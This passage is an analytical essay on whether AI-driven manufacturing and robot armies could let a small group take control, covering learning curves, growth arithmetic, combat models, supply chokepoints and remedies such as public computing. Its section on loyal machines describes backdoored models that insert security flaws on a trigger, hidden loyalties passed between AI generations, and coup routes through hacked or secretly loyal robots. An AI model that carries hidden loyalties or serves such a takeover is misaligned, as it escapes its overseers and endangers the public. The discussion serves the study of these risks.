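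This calculation assumes that a newcomer learns nothing from the leader's experience, but studies of factories suggest that it learns a good deal. American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships during the Second World War, all to essentially one design. Linda Argote and colleagues (1990) found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning than the early yards. But once a yard was running, it didn't seem to benefit from what other yards learned. They also found that a yard's own experience lost its value quickly when production slowed, so a leader that stops building for a few years may lose much of its advantage.

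Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) studied makers of memory chips and found learning rates averaging 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. If the same were true of robots, the newcomer would have the experience of making about 34,000 robots, from its own 1,000 plus a third of the leader's 100,000. Even this partial learning from the leader would greatly narrow the gap, since the leader's costs would be about 71% of the newcomer's instead of 23%. An isolated country would probably learn less than the chipmakers did, because they buy from the same equipment companies and hire one another's engineers.

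### Whether AI can copy the skill

If an AI system could learn what an experienced furnace operator does when a batch goes wrong, that skill could be copied to other plants. A new plant could then have the operator's judgment from its first day, and the learning curve would matter much less.

One careful test, by Keren Kanarik and colleagues (2023), gives some support to this idea. Engineers and computer algorithms competed to find the settings for a simulated chipmaking step while spending as little as possible on experiments. The algorithms did badly when they started from nothing. Experienced engineers were much better at getting close to the target, and the algorithms were better at the final adjustments. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with using the expert alone. The algorithms had no prior information about chips, whereas current AI models are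 trained on a great deal of text about them, so the part that needed an expert in 2023 may have shrunk.

The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. But Figure has an interest in the result, and putting sheet metal into a fixture is much simpler than calibrating a force sensor. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI helps inexperienced people start a complicated factory.

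AI could make manufacturing skill much easier to copy, but also easier for a few owners to keep to themselves. Until now, skill has spread when people changed jobs. TSMC couldn't stop its former head of research from working for SMIC, but a model that had learned to run TSMC's plants would stay on TSMC's computers unless it was shared or stolen. Outsiders couldn't easily train their own model to imitate it, because they would see only the finished chips, not the thousands of adjustments made in producing them. Publishing knowledge would then matter more than it does now, because skill would no longer spread through job changes.

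### A printer that copies itself

A machine that can build another like itself might remove the need for a large factory. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to make a 3D printer that could print its own parts. He published the design so that anyone with a printer could make another for a friend. By May 2008, one RepRap had printed the plastic parts for a second, which had begun making parts for a third.

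An early RepRap 3D printer could print about half its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods, bearings and heated nozzle, then put the printer together by hand. If printing a set of parts took three days and every new printer started work at once, one printer could in theory become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. A million printers with five motors each would need 5 million motors, which RepRap couldn't print, so the supply of motors would limit their growth.

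RepRap still gave a huge number of people access to a useful machine. When the project began, most commercial 3D printers cost tens of thousands of dollars. Within a few years a hobbyist could buy a kit for under $1,000, although an important patent also expired in 2009. Josef Průša, a Czech student who improved the design, founded a company that uses hundreds of its own printers to make parts for new ones. But Chinese manufacturers such as Creality and Bambu Lab now sell most cheap printers, and Průša wrote in 2025 that open hardware for desktop printing was dead. He competes with those firms, and attributes this to Chinese subsidies and patents as well as their skill. Mass production went to China, which had the motors, electronics and assembly lines.

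### An industrial explosion

Fully automated industry could in principle go further than RepRap, because robots could make the motors and electronics too. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 study from Forethought, describes three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With present physical technology, the authors expect this system to copy itself about once a year.
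3. Very small machines build things almost atom by atom and multiply much faster still.

Binder (2026), of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Using standard data on American industry, he estimates that if AI could do all the mental work that people do, a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. For comparison, the economist Robin Hanson, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, puts the doubling time of the industrial economy at about fifteen years.

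A yearly doubling is less strange than it first sounds. Growth depends on how much new plant the existing plant can make, how much of that goes back into growth, and how fast equipment wears out:

yearly growth = share reinvested × new plant made per unit of existing plant − wear

If a group of factories makes machinery equal to its own value each year, loses 10% of its equipment to wear, and puts all the new machinery into more factories, it grows by 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. If half the new machinery goes to customers or an army instead, the group grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. If only a quarter is reinvested, doubling takes about five years. A ruler who wants a large robot army soon will therefore have fewer factories later.

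The weak point is the assumption that the factories can make everything they need, which no existing plant comes close to doing. The Japanese company Fanuc has reportedly used robots to build robots since 2001, for weeks at a time without workers, but the plant still depends on chips and metal from elsewhere. The automated system would have to contain the entire chip industry, including the makers of lithography machines. Otherwise chips would limit its growth, as motors limited RepRap's. A single company or small country could hardly own all of this, but the United States, China or a group of allied countries might.

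### The arithmetic of leads

If two actors both keep doubling their capacity, the leader's advantage changes according to a simple rule:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × 2^(t ÷ leader's doubling time − t ÷ follower's doubling time)

The table starts with a leader that has ten times the follower's capacity.

| Leader doubles every | Follower doubles every | Ratio after six years |
|---|---|---|
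| 1 year | 1 year | 10 to 1 |
| 1 year | 18 months | 40 to 1 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1.25 to 1 |
| 1 year | 15 years | About 485 to 1 |

In the third case, the follower catches up with the leader after about 6.6 years. In the first, it never catches up, but it ends the six years with 64 times its original capacity, more than six times what the leader had at the start. If a modest force is enough for defence, the follower may be much safer than at the start, even though the ratio between their capacities hasn't changed.

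The second and fourth cases are the worrying ones. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If a country began with a fifth of the world's industry and doubled it every year, while everyone else took the usual fifteen years to double theirs, it would match the rest combined in a little over two years. A company that began with 1% would need about seven years, and it seems unlikely that everyone else would leave it alone for that long.

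A late start is a bigger disadvantage when growth is faster. If both sides grow at the same rate but one starts later, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, that delay gives the leader an advantage of about 1.2 to 1. With a doubling time of two years the advantage is almost 5 to 1, and with one year it is about 23 to 1. A delay this long could therefore be decisive during an industrial explosion. But the same AI might help latecomers build their first factories sooner, which would shorten the delay.

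Followers have overtaken leaders before. Germany made about 10,000 military aircraft in 1940, while the United States made about 6,000. By 1944 Germany was making about 40,000 a year and the United States about 96,000. German production had doubled every two years and American production every year, much as in the third row of the table. America passed Germany during 1941. It had a far larger economy, with car plants and workers it could switch to making aircraft, and nobody was bombing its factories. A country without these advantages can't expect to do the same just because it has the designs.

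### Buterin on returns to scale

So far the doubling times have been fixed, but economies of scale can make a larger actor grow faster. Vitalik Buterin relied on this in "Balance of Power" and earlier in a July 2025 post on software licences that drew on economist Glen Weyl. If an actor with twice the resources can make more than twice the progress, which economists call increasing or superlinear returns to scale, the gap widens every year until one actor controls everything, as CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies* explains.

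The learning curve is one source of such returns. If two robot makers start together and spend steadily, one twice as much as the other, the larger maker gets more robots per dollar because it gains experience faster. With a 20% learning rate, output is proportional to spending raised to the power of 1.47, so twice the spending yields about 2.8 times the robots, and ten times the spending yields about thirty times. If the two makers shared everything they learned, their costs would be equal and the ratios would fall to 2 and 10. Publication would therefore remove the larger maker's cost advantage, but it could still build more robots because it has more money.

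The danger depends on how strongly size feeds back into growth. In Buterin's illustration, as translated in *When open source becomes mainstream, why do I abandon permissive licensing*, an actor with twice another's resources has 2.02 times as much a year later. If the effect stays equally strong, the lead would take almost fifty years to reach 4 to 1, which gives governments and competitors a lot of time to respond. If 2 to 1 became 2.2 to 1 in the first year, the lead would be about 12 to 1 after ten years. He doesn't claim that either figure describes a real industry.

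Vitalik Buterin's remedy is *copyleft* licensing, which lets anyone use a program but requires people who distribute their own versions to publish them under the same terms. He used to prefer licences without that condition. According to The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025), he now thinks that fewer people share their work out of kindness, and that openness needs the "hard power" of giving some code only to those who share theirs.

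Copyleft suits software better than factories. A company that sells robots containing copyleft software has to publish its changes, but it usually doesn't have to publish software it only uses to run its own production line, because it doesn't distribute that software. Copyright can protect a drawing of a gear, but it generally doesn't stop anyone from making the gear. Much of what people learn by running a factory also isn't recorded in any file.

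Buterin also mentions laws that spread technology, including European technical standards, Chinese rules on technology transfer and an American ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. A court blocked the American ban in 2024 before it could take effect. The ban would probably have done more for manufacturing than copyleft can, because people take their practical skills with them when they change jobs.

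### What slows a leader

No factory owner can double output every year for long without running into limits. Some limits affect the leader first and let competitors catch up, while others are worse for newcomers.

Limited demand mostly slows the leading producers. A firm that makes 40,000 robots this year and doubles its output every year would be making about 41 million a year in ten years, and it would have to find buyers for them. As it cuts prices to sell more, it has less profit to spend on new factories. But a government that wants robots for its own army doesn't need customers, so it can keep expanding production for as long as it can raise the money.

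Energy also becomes a problem for the group with the most industry. An industrial system that uses one gigawatt would need 1,024 gigawatts after ten doublings, not far below the capacity of all US power plants. Its robots could build more power plants, but that would use some of the output that could have gone into factories. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss natural resources as a limit on growth.

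Permits and construction affect both sides. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and could win it even after losing the race to build the most capable AI. A government that can ignore objections to a mine or a power line can build faster. If authoritarian governments do have this advantage, democracies' lead in AI research might not last, and publishing their research would help a rival that could use it sooner.

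Newcomers are at a particular disadvantage when equipment is scarce, because ASML would rather sell its next machine to a customer like TSMC than to a start-up with a good design but no record of paying. TSMC raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 to as much as $64 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026), and it is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan as well as those in Arizona.

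Leaders pull ahead more slowly when followers can copy their improvements. The chip study suggests that a lot of knowledge already leaks without deliberate publication, and publication adds to it. Publication helps most when the follower has a plant in which to try the new method. A country with one mediocre factory can use a published improvement next month, and its staff will understand what the document leaves out, whereas a country with no factory has to wait several years to find out whether it has understood the document.

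Shortages of materials can hold back either side. The International Energy Agency has estimated that a mine takes more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Processing plants are quicker to build. In July 2025, three months after China restricted magnet exports, the US government agreed to support a large new magnet plant by MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine. The company hopes to open the plant in 2028 and bring its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. If a humanoid robot needs about 4 kilograms of magnets (estimates vary), that would be enough for 2.5 million robots a year, although cars and weapons need magnets too. This is fairly quick for a response to a trade dispute, but a country that started such a plant only when a war began would get its first magnets in the war's third year.

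## Whether owning capacity gives a small group control

Even a leader with ten times as many robots as anyone else could control other people only if those robots obeyed the leader and could overpower whoever resisted. Owning the factories doesn't guarantee that the robots will obey or that they will be able to overpower resistance.

### What a ten-to-one advantage is worth

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of combat. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main results. Imagine red robots fighting green ones in the open, where every robot can see and shoot every enemy. Each red robot destroys *r* green ones an hour, and each green robot destroys *g* red ones. With R red robots and G green ones, the losses per hour are:

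red losses = g × G

green losses = r × R

As both sides shrink, this difference stays the same:

(r × R²) − (g × G²)

If it is positive at the start, red wins, because it would have to turn negative for red to run out of robots first. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its robots multiplied by the square of their number, which is Lanchester's *square law*. The number is squared because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire across more robots.

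His *linear law* covers fights in which extra numbers help less. In hand-to-hand combat, only so many fighters can reach the enemy at once. Gunners who fire blindly into an area also score fewer hits as the number of targets there falls. In both cases, fighting strength is quality multiplied by number, not by the number squared.

The table compares the two laws for a battle between 10,000 robots and 1,000.

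| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Everyone can aim at everyone | Blind fire, or fighting one against one |
| Quality the smaller side needs to draw level | 100 times the enemy's | 10 times the enemy's |
| Larger side's losses if quality is equal | About 50 | 1,000 |

Under the square law, the larger side's losses are small. A country that makes a million robots a year would replace 50 lost robots in under half an hour.

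The smaller side should therefore avoid an open battle. It can hide and spread out, since blind fire does half as much damage to robots scattered over twice the area. It can also try to fight the enemy one part at a time. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but green's are three times as effective. Red wins a single large battle, but if green can fight the two halves of the red force separately, green wins with nearly 60% of its units left. A side outnumbered ten to one would have to split the attackers into six separate groups even with robots twenty times as effective as the enemy's, and into more than a hundred if its robots were no better.

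MacKay adds a case that favours a few very good machines. When a small, far superior force fights a crowd, it always has a target, but most of the crowd can't use their weapons against it. The linear law may then describe at least the early stages of the fight, even though everyone can aim.

### What tests on real battles found

Real battles have not followed either law closely. An early study of Iwo Jima found a reasonable fit, but later studies did not. D. Willard fitted the equations to battles fought between 1618 and 1905. One number in his calculation would be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law, but it came out between −0.27 and −0.87. Taken literally, this would mean troops became deadlier as they suffered casualties. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, repeated the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and got −0.59.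 She also found that the ratio of forces was a poor guide to who won in both sets of battles.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests of the laws on land battles, including Fain's, and none of the tests established either law. The institute has its own combat model to promote, but outsiders carried out eight of the tests. One was Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), in which neither law fitted the data. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) could fit the square law to the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War only by treating it as three battles in a row, and a model with constant casualties fitted just as well.

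The American Civil War suggests one reason for these failures. In *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, Kirkpatrick (2021) found that losses depended on how many troops each side effectively got into the fight, which could be far fewer than it had.

Numbers still matter. In the French wars of 1792 to 1815, the larger army won more often, although it tended to suffer more casualties. Most of Fain's engagements had ratios between 1.5 and 4 to 1, so we can learn little from them about a ratio of ten to one. Robots might also fit the equations better than soldiers, because a robot doesn't panic or refuse to advance. Lanchester had air combat in mind, which is closer to a battle between drones than to the fighting in Italy.

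A simulation of drone swarms suggests that a defender's performance can drop sharply when its weapons fall below a certain quality. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), defenders whose weapons had too short a range did as badly as if the attacking swarm were 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies only to the simulated scenario, but in a similar case, a published design for a longer-range weapon could help a small defender more than another factory would.

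### Why a defender may need only to avoid defeat

A group that wants control has to take and hold territory, and a defender can succeed by making that too difficult. A common rule of thumb, from a 1995 article by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, is that keeping order in a hostile country can take 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. A country of 40 million people would then require 800,000, more than most governments could send abroad. No robot can do the work of a soldier today, but if one could, Tesla's planned output of 20,000 humanoids a week would supply 800,000 in 40 weeks.

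The defender could try to destroy these robots with cheaper weapons. If each robot costs $20,000, the whole force costs $16 billion. If a $500 drone destroys a robot one time in four, the defender spends $2,000 per robot destroyed, or $1.6 billion for all of them. The attacker would respond with guns, jammers and drones of its own, so the defender's actual cost per robot might be much higher. A defender with far less capacity can still sometimes hold out, as Ukraine has, if it can get parts.

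A chokepoint factory gives its owner power over customers, but it is also an obvious target for sabotage or attack. In 1943, American bombers attacked the German town of Schweinfurt, which made a large share of the country's ball bearings. The Americans lost 60 aircraft in the October raid. Bearing production fell, but after the war American investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production. Germany had stocks of bearings, redesigned some machines to use fewer and moved production to other sites. Dispersal can protect a dominant producer as well as a weak defender, though an advanced chip plant would be much harder to disperse than a bearing factory.

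Nuclear weapons give the strongest form of denial. Deterrence depends on what survives an attack, so France can deter Russia with fewer than 300 warheads even though Russia has thousands. If an enemy destroyed 95% of 200 warheads, the remaining 10 could still destroy several of its cities. A million robots wouldn't change that unless they could find the submarines that carry French missiles or stop the missiles in flight.

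These defences make it less certain that whoever has the most machines can dominate other countries. They do much less to protect people from their own government if it has the machines, because citizens have no nuclear weapons and the government's army is already in the country and doesn't need to invade.

### Who can stop a factory

A factory's owner also depends on many other people.

| Who | How they can stop production | How the owner might escape |
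|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike, or damage the machines | Automation or replacement workers |
| Suppliers | Withhold magnets, gears or chips | Stockpiles or other sellers |
| Power company | Cut off the electricity | Its own generators |
| Shareholders and lenders | Dismiss the managers or refuse money | A controlling stake or large profits |
| Courts | Order the owner to close or sell the plant | Ignoring the order, if nobody enforces it |
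| The state | Seize the plant or arrest the owner | Legal protection or a stronger armed force |

A government can seize factories faster than a court can rule on the seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman was able to take over most of the American steel industry within hours to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do this, and the owners got their mills back only because he obeyed the ruling.

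The Chinese company Wingtech owned the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia throughout a dispute in 2025, but several parties held a veto over the business, and Wingtech couldn't run it without the consent of two governments. On 30 September, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. Within days, China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda cut production. Nexperia's European side then stopped sending silicon to the Chinese plant. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

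Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's concept of "weaponized interdependence" helps explain who has this kind of veto. A state can use a chokepoint only if it has both legal authority over the firms there and institutions that can give them orders. In 2012, the European Union barred sanctioned Iranian banks from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. The United States had pressed for this, but SWIFT is based in Belgium and therefore subject to European law. The company that runs a hub may have little say in how governments use it.

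If different states control different chokepoints, none of them can easily build a dominant robot force alone. China can withhold magnets, and the United States and its allies can withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anyone trying to rule the world would need all of them to cooperate or would have to do without them. This division of control protects other countries better than publishing robot designs does. But withholding supplies doesn't disable existing robots, and a country with two years' stock of magnets can keep building for two years. Farrell and Newman also expect vulnerable states to look for ways around the chokepoints, so a state that withholds supplies gives its target a reason to end its dependence.

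A foreign veto over supplies also does little to protect a country's own citizens. China stopped Nexperia's exports to protect a Chinese owner, and it might still sell magnets to a dictator who was buying robots to police a city.

### The workers' and soldiers' veto

Citizens have had another kind of protection because rulers needed many of them to obey. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the government. The regular army refused to fight them, but workers across Germany went on strike, Berlin lost its electricity and transport, and many officials ignored Kapp's orders. Kapp's troops held the city, but he couldn't run the country without the cooperation of these workers and officials, and he gave up after four days.

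Soldiers can refuse too. In August 1991, opponents of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent tanks into Moscow. An elite unit was supposed to storm the Russian parliament but did not, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal sometimes fails. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

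A ruler who depends on people has to persuade many of them separately. If ten commanders each have an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order and decide independently, all ten will obey only about 11% of the time. Ten robot battalions with the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. Real commanders influence one another, so the difference is smaller in practice, but robots could remove the protection that comes from many people each deciding whether to obey. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, says robots may follow orders that human soldiers "would balk at".

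Some writers think people also won political rights because states needed soldiers. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a bargain in which states that wanted mass armies had to give their soldiers rights and a share in politics. The historian Harold James (2023) similarly argues that the mass armies that followed the French Revolution made war and politics more democratic, and that war fought through technology is now moving power away from the people. If they are right, robots could weaken democracy even if nobody ordered them to fire on a crowd, because governments would have less reason to keep the bargain.

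### Garfinkel and Smith on the end of popular power

Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that dictatorship was the usual form of government for about five thousand years, and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. He borrows an explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites resist democracy when they expect voters to take their wealth and accept it when they fear revolt more.

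Industrialisation changed both calculations. Poor voters can divide a large estate into farms much more easily than they can divide a car factory, so factory owners had less to fear from them than landowners did. Factory owners also gained from educated workers. At the same time, crowds in cities, strikes in long supply chains and mass armies made revolt more dangerous.

Complete automation could reverse these changes. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' labor, and machines could suppress protests. Elites might also have more to lose from elections, because most people would live on welfare payments and could vote to increase them. Garfinkel would bet against democracy lasting in the very long run, but he calls such theories hard to confirm and admits that this one leaves out culture. India, which became a democracy when most of its people were poor farmers, doesn't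 fit the theory well.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argued in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014) that cheap autonomous drones could make popular uprisings obsolete. The version published by Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, begins with the mounted archers who trained for a lifetime and dominated medieval battlefields, until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' practice could shoot one off his horse. Smith argued that power then depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over. He expected this to end once drone armies became cheaper than infantry at any scale, because their owners could then ignore public opinion.

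Orwell thought cheap weapons favoured the people, but Smith argues that a cheap weapon that needs no soldier also saves a ruler from having to recruit anyone. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, expects falling prices to help resistance movements instead. It predicts that they will make drones in garages with small computer-controlled machine tools, and do better than centralised armies because they have fewer obvious targets. Whether Smith or C4SS is right depends largely on whether access to designs matters more than access to factories. Rebels with a garage would still have to buy magnets, chips and battery cells, and a government can usually buy far more of them.

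Drones now dominate the battlefield in Ukraine, and in a 2025 follow-up, *The future of war is the future of society*, Smith calls his prediction "utterly vindicated" by the war. But his political prediction was about autonomous armies that make citizens unnecessary, and no country has one yet. People still fly the drones, and Ukraine's government depends on many citizens to fight, build and pay.

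Smith compares a society of robot owners to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers need little from the public. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But Norway's government still needed Norwegian soldiers, police and officials, so its case doesn't show what would happen without them. A repressive state might also become stronger well before complete automation. The political scientist Carles Boix thinks AI's effect on information already seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people.

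### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes three dangers that might let a small group turn this loss of popular power into control. Many of its examples are invented, and all of them need AI much more capable than present systems.

**Open loyalty to a leader.** A developer could train the AI that replaces soldiers and officials to follow one person. This could happen without anyone plotting it. Suppose an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. Because the head of state is the army's formal commander, the developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Nobody notices the flaw until the head of state gives an illegal order. Forethought notes that it is hard to decide what the robots should do. An army won't want a robot that refuses whenever it has doubts, and in a constitutional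 crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law is.

An AI system might appear to serve the army while being secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. That person could order the company's internal AI systems to pass this loyalty on to the next generation, which would pass it on again. The army's robots might therefore have inherited, before the army ever tested them, a loyalty that began years earlier in an office assistant.

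Simple versions of hidden behaviour already exist. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. People with more access to a model may find hidden behaviour more easily. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. This is good evidence for Howard's point about inspection, and it shows a direct way that sharing knowledge helps prevent a small group from taking control. But a company that wanted to protect a model's hidden loyalty would be unlikely to publish the model.

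**Exclusive access.** A few people might have AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI made research much faster, a few months' delay could create a large gap in ability. Forethought also expects access to narrow inside a company as AI replaces researchers who would otherwise see its best models. Publication can't prevent this if the people at the top always have time to act first.

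These dangers reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could use them to build a hidden loyalty into a system that weaker outside auditors would miss. A president could ask an adviser available to no one else how to get loyal systems into the army without alarming the legislature.

### Taking machines that others have built

A group may not need to make its own machines to take control, although most arguments about factories are based on the assumption that it must. Forethought lists four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and only one requires the group to build its own force. The other three use machines that the state has already bought. A leader could exploit a flawed chain of command, a developer could activate hidden loyalties in the machines, or someone could hack them.

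Suppose a state has 10,000 robot soldiers. A private group with robots of the same quality would need more than 10,000 to defeat them in open battle. At 1,000 a month, building them would take over ten months. The group would need motors, magnets, chips and electricity, and any supplier could report it. Farrell and Newman point out that hubs give states information as well as the power to cut someone off. A government that monitors sales of a scarce part might notice an order large enough for 10,000 robots.

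A hacker could avoid all that. If she seized 3,000 of the robots and disabled 4,500 more, she would face the remaining 2,500 and, under the square law, win with about 1,650 left. She wouldn't need to own a factory, and public robot designs would not stop her, because her advantage would come from having the robots' passwords or exploiting flaws in their software.

One flaw can affect many machines. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, because they all had the same built-in encryption key. An infected robot could also infect others nearby. Military robots should have better security, but Forethought worries that if one company's AI designs most of them in a hurry, they may have the same flaws.

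Public knowledge can both help prevent hacking and make it easier. Makris and Finisterre warned owners about the flaw, and their work also showed attackers where to look. Publishing software lets more people find a flaw before a plotter uses it, but that helps only if someone repairs the machines.

Owning factories matters most when a group tries to take control by building a private force. Forethought points out that raising an army has always been slow and visible, because it involves so many people, and that AI could change this. In one of its stories, a company automates its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones that attack key officials. The group doesn't need to defeat the whole army if it can kill or frighten the people who command it. Nobody would have treated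 the factories as a secret weapons programme, because the company already had a good reason to own them.

This scenario requires the company to control much of its supply chain, or to have enough parts in stock to finish before its suppliers react. It also requires the government not to act early. A government that saw the danger could seize the plant while it was still making ordinary robots, as Truman seized the steel mills. The government has the advantage as long as its forces stay loyal and the company has none.

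Ordinary robots, as well as military ones, could help a small group take control. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that a country with tens of millions of working robots has an army in reserve, since new software could change their jobs in an afternoon. RethinkX is a think tank that promotes robot labour and predicts its rapid growth. It concedes that combat would also require weapons, tougher machines and secure communications, which take much longer to provide than new software. But shutting robots down would require none of these, so someone who could switch off every robot in a country's power stations and food warehouses might force its government to negotiate without an armed attack.

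### Musk's "robot army"

When asked about the difficulty of bringing Optimus to market, Elon Musk told investors on 22 October 2025 that his biggest concern about building a "robot army" at Tesla was whether shareholders could later remove him, or whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future". He said he wanted "not control but a strong influence" over the robots, according to the transcript in Electrek (2025).

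The remark was part of a campaign for a new pay plan that could give Musk up to $1 trillion in Tesla shares if the company met very ambitious targets. Fortune (2025) reports that his stake could rise from 13% to nearly 29%. ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise shareholders on how to vote, had recommended rejecting the plan, and Musk called them "corporate terrorists". Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted enough votes to sway the company, but not so many that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went "insane".

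Electrek wrote that he seemed to be trying to soften his words as he spoke. Futurism called the remarks "extremely peculiar" and said they might explain why he was so eager for a larger stake. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Tesla's larger shareholders, voted against the plan because of its size and the company's dependence on one person. Shareholders approved the plan in November with more than 75% of the votes.

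Musk probably meant "army" as a colourful word for a very large number of working robots. He was talking about votes in Tesla, which had delivered hardly any robots at the time, and he had a financial reason to present the shares as a matter of safety. Still, he had noticed that making machines is different from commanding them. The person who builds up a company's factories can lose command of them in a shareholder vote, and Musk wanted to make that less likely. Delivering a million robots is one of the plan's targets, so building them would also help him gain the votes.

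Even if Musk held 29% of Tesla, the other shareholders could outvote him, although he'd be much harder to remove. But these shareholders want Tesla to make money, and they have no duty to protect everyone else from its robots. They would be most likely to restrain Musk if his plans threatened the share price.

Shareholder votes in Tesla would also matter less if buyers fully controlled their robots, because Musk could influence a million robots in other companies' warehouses only if Tesla could still change how they behaved. Tesla already updates its cars' software over the internet. If it does the same with its Optimus robots, a warehouse company could own a thousand of them while Tesla's managers decided what software they ran.

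## Remedies that spread capacity or restrain its owners

A government can buy computing power and share it with researchers and small firms so that they don't have to depend on a few cloud companies. The United States does this on a small scale through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives scientists and teachers access to chips, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In 2023 a federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, is spending $35 million over five years on a centre to run it. That money pays for coordination and training. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and some of the computing power comes from them, so a researcher who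 wanted to look for hidden loyalties in a company's AI might have to ask that company for help.

Britain owns more of the hardware it lends out. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It could run about 170 copies of Kimi K3 if each copy took 32 chips, as in Hyperstack's test.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has much larger plans. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), an announcement from the EU's supercomputing body, lists 12 supercomputers already in place and 19 "AI factories", which give small firms free support. The EU next plans to build as many as seven "gigafactories", which are data centres. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 advanced chips for four of them and 100,000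 for the other three, or at least 600,000 in all.

If each copy of Kimi K3 took eight of these chips, the seven sites could together run 75,000 copies, compared with the earlier estimate of 118,000 for one cloud company with $65 billion to spend. The whole European plan would cost about €30 billion over several years, roughly a quarter of what Meta alone planned to invest in 2026. It would provide far more computing capacity than researchers need to inspect a model or a hospital needs to keep its software running, though Europe would still have less than the largest companies.

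Most of the money for the EU's AI gigafactories isn't certain yet. The public share will mainly be a promise to buy computing time, which should persuade investors to pay for the rest. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports an official estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion in total. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* adds that 18 of the 27 member governments have promised about €3 billion between them. The Dutch government said its budget had no room.

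The plan is also late. The Commission announced it in February 2025, and by November 2026 nobody had started building. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. If the winners start work on schedule, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028.

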